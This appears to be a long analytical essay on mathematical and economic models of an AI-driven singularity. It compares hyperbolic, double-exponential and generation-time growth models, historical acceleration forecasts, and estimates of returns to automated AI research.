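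Such dates look more precise than they are, because research advances in steps whose timing nobody controls. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from figures by Chan and colleagues, with an exponent of 1.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 0.76 times as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months and the model reaches infinity at about 19 months. If each doubling instead arrives at a random moment, with the same average waiting times, 19 months is only the average date. Li and colleagues' results imply that the date falls between about 10 and 32 months in nine cases out of ten. As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time remaining, even for an observer who knows all the parameters. The paper presents these numbers as illustrations of the model, not as forecasts.

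### Double exponential growth

If dA/dt is a power of A, growth is either at most exponential or singular. Kurzweil preferred a third possibility. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, he doubted that anyone could justify an exponent above 1, and instead proposed multiplying the number of users of a network, n, by its value to each user, which grows with log n. The network's total value is then n log n. Applied to A, this gives dA/dt = A log A.

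The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. Suppose A rises from 10 to 100 in the first year. On an exponential curve it would reach 1,000 after two years and 100,000 after four. On Kurzweil's curve the number of zeros doubles every year, so A is 10,000 after two years and 10¹⁶ after four. A hyperbola with m = 2 and the same first year would reach infinity six weeks into the second year. The double exponential eventually overtakes every exponential, which makes it super-exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

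Felten overlooks this case in his series. He argues that growth can be at most exponential because the growth rate will never literally become infinite. But Kurzweil's curve grows faster than exponentially, and its growth rate never becomes infinite.

Ord arrived at the same equation before he learned of Kurzweil's proposal. In his version, A is the number of AI researchers, and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their number because they learn a little from one another. He also gives a general test for equations of the form dA/dt = f(A) with f always positive. Growth is singular if the sum of the times dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity, is finite. For A log A the sum is infinite, but only just. When Moravec squared a similar logarithmic factor, his model again reached infinity at a finite date. In continuous models, Kurzweil's law therefore falls in a very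 narrow range between exponential and hyperbolic growth, and a small error in the assumptions is enough to leave that range.

Kurzweil rejected hyperbolic growth because a finite world cannot contain infinite knowledge. This is a good reason to expect a hyperbola to fail before the date when it reaches infinity, but a poor reason to reject it for the years before it fails. Sandberg makes this point against growth theorists who require knowledge to be finite at every future date and above zero at every past one. If the speed at which knowledge grows is proportional to a power of its current level, only exponential growth meets both requirements, so they conclude that growth must be exponential. Sandberg sees no reason why an abstract model should hold for all time. Physicists use theories of gravity that contain infinities, and treat the infinities as places where the theories no longer apply.

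### Improvement that comes in rounds

All these equations assume that each gain in capability immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company trains a system and uses it for AI research, and much of the benefit arrives only when the successor is ready. Ord calls the length of each round the generation time, by analogy with the spread of a disease. His paper's main result concerns what happens when this time does not shrink to zero.

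With the strongest feedback in the table, m = 2, the continuous equation is dA/dt = A², and if A starts at 1 it reaches infinity after one year. Suppose instead that improvement comes in yearly rounds, each of which adds A² to A. Then A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, and then 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. After six years it is about 10¹³. This is double exponential growth, which is faster than any exponential, but A is still finite at every date because only a finite number of rounds come before it and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length.

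Doubling time does not reveal this. In the sixth year of the example, A doubles about every 17 days on average, and its doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero in later years, although the generation time is still one year. Ord concludes that a shrinking doubling time is evidence of super-exponential growth but not of singular growth. Suppose a measure of capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. Continued indefinitely, this pattern gives e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which never reaches infinity, although an economist might read the first three months as a hyperbola.

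Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds before some date. Ord's theorem states exactly when it occurs:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition.
- A must rise above every finite level as the rounds continue.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. If the second fails, A stays below some limit however many rounds there are. If both hold, there is a date by which A has passed every finite level.

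To meet the first condition, the generation time must go to zero fast enough that all the rounds together take a finite time. Suppose the rounds last 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year, and so on. The first million rounds take only about 14 years, but the total has no upper limit, so growth is not singular, even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the rounds are slightly shorter, with round n lasting 1/n^1.01 of a year, all the infinitely many rounds are over after about 101 years. Growth is then singular even if round n adds only 1/n to A, a gain that gets smaller every time.

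Li and colleagues reach a matching result with a different method. They keep a continuous equation but make progress depend on the AI systems of some months earlier, because new systems take time to deploy. Any fixed delay, however short, turns singular growth into a double exponential.

### The same doublings with a shortest round

Ord condenses Solomonoff's model into a simple series. AI researchers run on computers and work to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or four years, so speed is infinite at the end of year four, and both of Ord's conditions hold.

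Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because somebody has to manufacture and install the new chips. The first four rounds still take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and every later round takes 0.25 years. Ten doublings, a thousandfold rise in speed, then take 3.75 + 6 × 0.25 = 5.25 years. From the fourth round on, speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth of sixteenfold per year.

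| Shortest possible round | Growth by the end of year 4 | Thousandfold after | Millionfold after | Final growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | infinite | just under 4 years | just under 4 years | no final rate |
| one month | 64-fold | 4.3 years | 5.1 years | 4,096-fold |
| three months | 32-fold | 5.25 years | 7.75 years | 16-fold |
| one year | 8-fold | 11 years | 21 years | 2-fold |

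The minimum round length removes the infinity in every row, but its practical effect depends on how long it is. A one-month minimum delays the thousandfold rise by less than four months, which gives people hardly any more time to react, while a one-year minimum delays it by seven years. Ord's theorem therefore shouldn't reassure someone who fears a fast takeoff unless the minimum is long.

Many arguments assume exponential growth after takeoff without explaining why it should be exponential. The example gives one explanation, which is that generation time may have a minimum. If each generation multiplies capability by a constant factor, growth becomes exponential once generation time reaches that minimum.

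### From a human-speed exponential to a plateau

Ord uses this idea to describe a trajectory with four phases. In phase 0, human researchers drive AI progress, and capability grows exponentially at their pace. In phase 1, AI systems do more and more of the research, the rounds get shorter, and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. In phase 2, the rounds have reached their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, at the AI systems' pace. In phase 3, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off, which makes the second exponential the early part of an S-shaped curve.

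Ord assumes that a minimum exists, and he has good grounds for it. Some rounds of improvement, such as developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines, take decades. Developing better training methods takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools, in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes the system good at research. Ord expects improvements to the scaffold alone to run out quickly. There would be no minimum only if every step essential to the explosion could become arbitrarily fast.

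The assumption that each round multiplies capability by the same factor is much less secure. Ord finds it plausible, but his argument for the minimum doesn't support it. If each round adds a fixed amount instead, capability grows linearly in phase 2. If improvements get harder to find and the percentage gain shrinks from round to round, growth is slower than exponential. If the percentage gain rises, growth is super-exponential even with rounds of fixed length. Exponential growth is the borderline case, as m = 1 is in the continuous equation. Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale used to measure capability, as it did in chess.

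The growth rate also depends on the factor by which each round multiplies capability. Suppose the shortest round is three months and each round brings a 10 percent gain. Capability then grows by 46 percent a year, and a thousandfold rise takes about 18 years, compared with about 20 years for a two-year doubling time. A machine-speed exponential could thus look much like Moore's law, which Felten used as his example of exponential growth without an explosion.

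Finally, Phase 2 requires that the rounds reach their minimum length before capability reaches its ceiling. In the three-month version of Solomonoff's example, steady exponential growth begins when computers are eight times as fast as they were at the start. If physical or other limits stopped progress below that level, growth would accelerate and then level off, with no exponential phase after takeoff.

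## Judging the argument from past acceleration

The oldest argument for the singularity premise is that technology has accelerated for as long as anyone can trace it and will therefore continue to. Kurzweil (2001) presented this as a law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He argued that each stage of evolution, biological or technological, supplies the tools for the next, which therefore takes less time. The first cells took billions of years to develop, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web took a few years. He estimated that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

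The figure of 20,000 requires counting each decade at the rate it reaches only at its end. A smooth curve with the same doubling time gives about 14,800. More seriously, nobody can measure a year of progress. The stages come from a list of milestones, and whoever compiles the list knows the recent past in more detail, which by itself makes recent milestones look closer together.

Kurzweil argues that although a single technology follows an S-curve, overall growth continues because a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. Computing has moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and he expected integrated circuits to be replaced by 2019. This is a fair answer to the objection that the whole trend must end when transistors stop shrinking, but it rests on only four transitions. Each successor was a separate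 invention, and the limits of vacuum tubes did not guarantee that someone would invent the transistor.

The physicist Theodore Modis draws the opposite conclusion from much the same history of milestones. He thinks the whole succession of technologies follows one large logistic, or S-shaped, curve and that we live near its steepest part, so change will soon slow down. On a logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10 percent of the ceiling, growth still runs at 90 percent of its original rate, so early data fit an exponential and a logistic about equally well. Biologists have fitted logistic curves to populations of fruit flies in milk bottles, where the bottle sets the ceiling. Nobody knows the ceiling for technology, so Modis's forecast of a slowdown depends on an estimate for which past growth provides little evidence.

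### Kurzweil's curve for computing

The best data in Kurzweil's essay concern price-performance, the number of operations per second that a fixed sum of money buys. He plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth gives a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that computing was on a double exponential curve.

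Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity comes from extending this curve. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ operations per second. The world will then spend a trillion dollars a year on computing, adding at least 10²⁶ operations per second every year, which is his estimate for all living human brains together. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ operations per second, and each year's new computers will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which is where he places the singularity. AI Impacts finds no reason why the singularity should come at a billion times human capacity rather than when machines first match it.

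Kurzweil restated the case around the release of his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He told the radio programme Science Friday that a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second in 1939 and now buys 135 billion. He called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase, although his two figures give about 19 quadrillion. Either increase implies a doubling about every year and a half, so the error matters less than the change in how he described the record. He now called it "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", whereas in 2001 he had stressed that the line bent upward. His date of 2045 depends on that bend.

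Recent measurements fit the straight line. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, a doubling time of 1.7 years. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, gives doubling times of 2.46 years for graphics chips in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. All three are longer than the one year Kurzweil gave for 2001. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that $1,000 should have bought about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023, and that even Kurzweil's data fall two orders of magnitude short.

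The table starts from Kurzweil's figure of 135 billion operations per dollar, dates it to 2023, and assumes that price-performance doubles every 1.7 years after that. The resulting dates are rough because Epoch measures only AI chips and gives most weight to Nvidia's expensive ones.

| Operations per second for $1,000 | Date on Kurzweil's curve | Date with a doubling time of 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|
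| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁷ | early 2030s | 2039 |
| 10²⁶ | mid-2040s | about 2090 |

If Kurzweil's acceleration has stopped, that delays cheap computers with the power of a brain by less than ten years and the singularity by about 45. The delay barely weakens an argument that depends on such computers, but it almost completely undermines one that depends on his date for the singularity.

A LessWrong essay, *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, still defends Kurzweil's original curve. It adds one graphics card from 2023 to his plot, finds the trend since 1900 essentially intact, and concludes that doubling times of two or three years are poor guides to the future. A few slow years would prove little against a century of growth, but the plot covers more than sixteen orders of magnitude, so a hundredfold shortfall looks small on it.

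Total processing power is growing much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, doubling every nine months. Buyers are spending more as well as getting more for each dollar. Kurzweil's law allows for rising spending, since he expected better returns to attract more resources, but spending cannot outgrow the economy forever.

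### The population that was to become infinite

World population offers a rare chance to see how a forecast from past acceleration turned out. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted them with the formula

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. This is almost exactly a hyperbola. The typical error was 7 percent. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, with a margin of five and a half years. The exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

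Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the date was reliable. They calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the figures available in his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the formula did better than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby could still publish a paper called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But from about 1993 the population fell behind the formula, which gives 47 billion people for the start of 2023, when there were about eight billion. The day passed without incident, as reported in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), which wrongly calls the model exponential.

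The fit was good because population growth really had sped up as the population grew. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people who can communicate form ever larger "coalitions" against nature, so that a larger population grows at a higher percentage rate. The forecast was wrong because, as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains, better medicine, hygiene and food had driven the growth by keeping more children alive, and families had fewer children once most of them survived. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) puts the peak growth rate at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and finds that it has since halved. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

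Von Foerster's single law may not have held even in the past. Using better data, Yakovenko (2025) finds in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030 fits the population only from 1700 to 2000. Before 1700, the population followed a slower curve, and he attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

Yakovenko then replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. He chose the formula because it keeps the inverse of the population from reaching zero, and it doesn't include a birth rate. The population was already 8.06 billion in 2023, so at 1 percent growth a year it would pass his peak in about two years. The United Nations forecasts a peak that is a quarter higher and 54 years later. Both forecasts start from much the same population figures, so we can't tell from the past curve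 which is right.

### From people to output

The economist Michael Kremer (1993) offered a reason for the hyperbola. According to Roodman, he built on the demographer Ronald Lee's work and on population figures going back a million years. Kremer's argument assumes that each person has the same chance of finding a useful idea. Anyone can use an idea without using it up, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. As long as most people live near subsistence, better technology feeds more people, who have more ideas. The growth rate then rises in proportion to the population, which is the case m = 2.

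The model predicts accelerating growth only while extra output leads to extra people. It fit the data while that was true and failed when richer families began to have fewer children. People went on having ideas, but extra output no longer led to extra people.

Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used economic output instead of population because output growth has slowed less and output may better reflect the capacity to innovate. He illustrates the feedback with an economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling both the inputs and the technology quadruples output, which funds four times the investment. In the next generation, each stock rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36. If technology stayed the same, output would only double each generation.

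Roodman fitted the growth law to his estimates of world output, which rise from about $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE, when there were four million people, to about $74 trillion in 2019. He added random shocks to the law, hoping to make infinite output only one possibility among several, but it remained almost certain. Half of the simulated paths starting from 2019 reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. The chance is this small because the calculation leaves out the possibility that the growth law itself is wrong, so we can learn little from it about the real world.

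Roodman tested the law by fitting it to the data up to each date and comparing the next figure with simulated paths. If the model were right, the actual figures would fall evenly among those paths. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 exceeded at least 90% of them, and all four figures since 1990 were low. Periods of fast and slow growth seem to cluster. A commenter in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* estimates that allowing for this would delay Roodman's explosion by at least 20 to 40 years.

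The economist Robin Hanson (2000) modelled the same history of world output differently, as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each faster than the last. On this reading, growth continues at a steady rate until a new mode overtakes the present one, rather than accelerating smoothly towards a date, and past growth gives little indication of when the new mode will take over.

### Nordhaus's tests

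Another check is to work out what an economy approaching a singularity would look like. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) accepts that computing has improved very rapidly, but points out that production also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between inputs when relative prices change. If it is above 1, producers replace other inputs with cheap computing, computing's share of the economy rises, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly limit growth, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference.

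In Nordhaus's simulation, capital improves by 10 percent a year, labour stays constant and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Growth accelerates sharply after about 70 years. He then checked American data for signs of such an economy. Most of those data end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
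| Productivity growth accelerates | Slower since 1970 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly | Negative |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Rising | Positive |
| Official figures miss rapid productivity growth | No broad sign of it outside the technology industries | Negative |
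| Consumers spend a larger share on goods whose prices fall fastest | A slightly smaller share | Negative |

Only two of the seven tests came out positive, and Nordhaus calls those two weak. If the two trends continue, annual growth will pass 20 percent, his threshold for a singularity, in about a century or more.

The results are good evidence that no economic takeoff was under way by the mid-2010s, but weaker evidence about later decades. Nordhaus gets his dates by assuming that present trends continue steadily, although under the hypothesis he is testing they would speed up. His own simulated economy also grows for decades before the runaway, so a similar economy might fail several of the tests at first. And an AI system that could do most human work would raise the elasticity, and this change could not be seen in data from before the system existed.

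### When a trend deserves trust

Defenders of the premise reply, as Sandberg does, that a growth model can hold for years even if it eventually reaches infinity. When Roodman adds natural resources to his model, the explosion uses them up and output collapses. He thinks that another economic explosion is likely if the long-run pattern continues and that AI is the most plausible cause, but he does not expect infinite output.

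This reply keeps the feedback but not the predicted date, because knowing that a model must fail before it reaches infinity doesn't show when it will fail. Von Foerster's hyperbola failed about 33 years before the date at which it predicted infinity. Roodman's growth law began to overestimate output in the 1990s, more than 50 years before its predicted date.

The stronger part of the defence is that AI could restore the feedback loop that once accelerated growth. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argues that growth accelerated for most of the last 10,000 years because higher output increased labour, capital and technology together. In the late nineteenth century, higher output stopped producing more labour, and capital and technology were not enough to keep growth accelerating. If AI systems can do the work of people, a richer economy can buy more chips and run more AI workers,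 so higher output would increase labour again. The loop might also run faster than before, because a child takes about twenty years to become a worker and a factory can make a chip in months.

History gives some support to the argument's claim that growth accelerates when output increases all the important inputs, but none to its claim that AI will be able to replace human labour. If AI does nine-tenths of the work and people have to do the rest, a shortage of people can still limit total output.

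A trend deserves more trust when someone can name the steps by which growth in a quantity speeds up its further growth, and can measure each step without using the curve. Von Foerster explained the acceleration in population by coalitions, but he tested that explanation only by fitting the population curve. Anyone who had tracked the number of children per family could have seen the acceleration ending in the 1960s and 1970s, while his formula was still predicting population better than the demographers were. Another warning that a step has changed or is missing is when predictions miss in the same direction several times in a row, as Roodman's have since 1990.

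Kurzweil's law describes a feedback loop in which better tools help people make the next ones. But his graph shows only the price of computing. It would look the same if engineers had kept up the pace by doing more and more work, and that growth would slow once companies could no longer hire enough of them. Forecasting growth after a takeoff requires knowing how much research AI systems can do and how much that research improves their successors.

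## Testing whether AI research can feed on itself

A takeoff requires AI systems whose research makes their successors better at research. Philosophers have argued on general grounds that this feedback loop would lead to runaway improvement, and economists have tried to measure how strong it is.

### From AI to AI++

David Chalmers gave the philosophical argument its best-known form in 2010. He uses AI for a machine of ordinary human intelligence, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one far more intelligent still. His premises are that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Ordinary engineering might be enough for AI+, since refining the method that produced a human-level machine would probably produce a slightly better one. AI++ takes a long chain of improvements, and for these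 Chalmers relies on the machines' ability to design better successors.

He supports this step with the proportionality thesis, which holds that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine can design a successor 25 percent more intelligent than itself, and every successor can do the same, the machines are a thousand times as intelligent after 31 rounds. If the gain instead shrinks by a tenth each time, from 25 percent to 22.5 and then to about 20, intelligence never exceeds about ten and a half times its starting level. Both series begin with the same successor, so the argument depends on the rise being proportionate in every round.

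Thorstad objects that Chalmers supports proportionality with one observation, the example of Alan Turing and the computer. The example treats intelligence and a talent for design as the same thing. It also covers a single moment, which was favourable because computing was just starting and the easy improvements were still available. A sceptic can accept that proportionality held then but deny that it will hold through dozens of later rounds. Thorstad also doubts that Turing's advantage was small, since inventing the computer is good evidence that it was large.

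This leaves the thesis without support, but it does not show that AI++ is out of reach. Chalmers's conclusion can survive some diminishing returns. If the 25 percent gain shrinks by a hundredth each round rather than a tenth, the thousandfold rise takes 37 rounds, compared with 31 if the gain never shrinks, and the limit is about 17 billion times the starting level. A critic therefore needs more than an anecdote to show that returns diminish quickly, as does an advocate to show that they diminish slowly.

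### Bostrom's ratio

In Nick Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the quality-weighted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. The formula is little more than a definition, so the argument depends on Bostrom's reasons for thinking that recalcitrance will stay low while machines supply more and more of the effort.

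Thorstad finds several of these reasons plausible but thinks Bostrom concludes too much from them. Engineers could simplify a computer copy of a human brain to make it run faster. They could also give an AI system more hardware, or the entire Library of Congress to read. Thorstad expects gains from all of these but doesn't see how they would lead to superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has taken us only so far. This is a little too quick, because no one person has read more than a small fraction of the library, and a mind that had absorbed it all would be something new. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that general reasoning might at some level become good enough to improve itself. Thorstad says these suggestions only restate the hope they are meant to support.

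Bostrom's remaining evidence is his claim that capability has historically doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, citing the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up Moore's law took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model would not produce even exponential growth.

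The best reply to this is that Bloom's eighteenfold rise is in the effort needed for each *doubling*, whereas Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each *unit*. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold in those 43 years, and so did the number that engineers added each year. This took eighteen times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Anyone who uses hardware as a proxy for intelligence can therefore cite Bloom's figures as evidence of falling recalcitrance. Thorstad's objection then depends on his other claim, that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware. How much more slowly depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

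In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) works out what happens if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Suppose optimization power equals intelligence I and recalcitrance is 1 + I/100. While I is small, growth is almost exponential. Once I is far above 100, the system gains just under 100 units a year, so growth is nearly linear.

Benthall also gives a reason to expect rising recalcitrance. Intelligence includes prediction, and a system can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy has a maximum, and the hardware limits speed. The only intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions is to learn from data, and the system has to interact with the outside world to collect it. This shows that a program cannot improve for ever by rewriting itself on a fixed computer, but it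 does not show that today's programs are near the limit.

### More researchers against harder problems

Economists study both sides of Bostrom's ratio as research productivity, which falls over time in most fields. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields dropped by 15 percent. Thorstad adds that machines would avoid one cause of the decline, the years people need to master existing knowledge, but the easy discoveries will already have been made.

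Falling productivity does not by itself mean slower progress, because the number of researchers can grow. The economist Charles Jones wrote down a standard equation for this in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

For AI software, A is computational efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many people working at the same time make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, doubling efficiency lowers its percentage growth rate by 29 percent with the same researchers. Growth is slower than exponential for any β above zero if the number of human researchers is fixed.

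That changes if AI systems do the research. Their labour is processing power C multiplied by efficiency A, so Ord puts CA in place of L:

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this is the growth law dA/dt = kA^m with m = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ. Each doubling also uses up easy ideas, which lowers the percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^β. The percentage growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, meaning that the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. When research effort grows at a steady rate, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort, so researchers can estimate it from historical data.

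Ord uses r for the exponent that this report calls m, while most of the literature on software uses r for λ/β. Both quantities equal 1 at the threshold between slowing and accelerating growth, but elsewhere they differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 and m is 1.1. With λ = 0.12 and β = 0.1, λ/β is again 1.2 but m is only 1.02, and the acceleration is much weaker.

The equation also lets us express the philosophers' disagreement as different values of β. If effort is never duplicated (λ = 1), Bostrom's falling recalcitrance corresponds to β = 0, meaning doublings never get harder, and gives m = 2. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to β = 1 and exponential growth. Benthall's rising recalcitrance approaches β = 2 and linear growth. Bloom's data for chips give a β of about 0.2.

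### A tenth above or below the threshold

The table shows how much depends on a small difference between λ and β. All times are multiples of the first doubling.

| λ − β | m | r if λ = 0.6 | First 3 doublings | 10 doublings | 30 doublings | The 30th doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 7.5 | 13 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 3.2 | 13.9 | 97.5 | 7.5 |

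After three doublings, when efficiency has risen eightfold, the times in the top and bottom rows each differ from the middle row's by only about 7 percent, and nobody measures AI progress that precisely. After thirty doublings, a billionfold rise, the time in the bottom row is more than seven times that in the top row. So we could learn little from the early years of a takeoff about how it ends, unless somebody had measured λ and β separately.

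In this model, exponential growth after takeoff requires r to be exactly 1 only if processing power is constant, as it is in the table. If processing power also grows exponentially and r is below 1, the equation has a steady solution in which AI labour grows exponentially, with a doubling time (1 − r) times that of processing power. If processing power doubles every two years, AI labour doubles every year for r = 0.5, about every five months for r = 0.8 and about every ten weeks for r = 0.9.

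This may be the best defence of the assumption that growth after takeoff is exponential. It works for a range of values of r and allows for diminishing returns. But it needs hardware to keep improving at a steady rate, because when r is below 1 and hardware stops improving, the growth of AI labour slows.

### Estimates of the returns ratio

Bloom's figures for Moore's law give a rough estimate of r for chips. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort doubled a little over four times and the transistor count about 21 times, so r was about 5. Thorstad cites this record as a prime example of falling productivity, but it also suggests that progress in chips would have accelerated if computers had done the research and nothing else had held it back. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, also find that returns diminish much more slowly in hardware than elsewhere.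 In their model, automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of final goods. However, chip research also needs factories and materials, which computers cannot supply just by doing the research.

The estimates for software are lower and less certain. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) surveyed methods for estimating idea production, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimated the returns to AI software research. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), both studies find that software progress does not accelerate without some further feedback, which means that β is above zero. Eth and Davidson nevertheless argue that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI systems do all the research. Their estimates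 are not independent evidence. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) acknowledges that both it and Eth and Davidson's paper draw heavily on work by Besiroglu and colleagues.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways. They first compared research effort, measured by the number of published papers, with estimates of how fast software had improved in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was very large and some estimates were below 1.

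They then used figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing made up an estimated two-thirds of the research budget and staff one-third, so the combined inputs, weighted by those shares, grew about 3.2-fold a year. The efficiency of language models rose about threefold a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the inputs gives an r of about 0.96, so two methods applied to the same technology produce estimates on opposite sides of the threshold.

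Ho and Whitfill distrust both results. Papers on language models leave out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections from computer vision. The figures for OpenAI leave out the academic research the company relies on. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. But the usual calculation assumes that AI researchers can replace every other input. If the researchers need computers for experiments, and the number of computers stays fixed, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction divides r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1.

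Ho and Whitfill also think that Jones's equation may fail. Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times over. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many copies of a star researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The equation puts no limit on how much work can happen at once, so it implies that an enormous number of researchers would finish almost immediately. It also counts researchers without accounting for their ability. An unlimited supply of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, might achieve very little. Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments that give randomly chosen researchers different computing budgets and record how much software progress each group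 makes.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives software about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. It gives about 65 percent to a loop in which AI systems develop better chip technology, and about 80 percent to one in which they help to produce more chips. Forethought explains its reasoning only qualitatively and bases it on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden that was still forthcoming at the time. The loop most likely to accelerate is also the slowest, which matters for the speed of takeoff. Factories take years to build, whereas better software can spread in days.

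### When several loops add up

Self-improvement can also run through the rest of the economy, where higher output pays for more chips and so for more AI workers. Davidson and his co-authors model when this loop, combined with the research loops, overcomes diminishing returns. The result depends on the share of income that goes to workers, how fast returns diminish, and the share of tasks that AI systems perform. In their model, automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector is enough for explosive growth.

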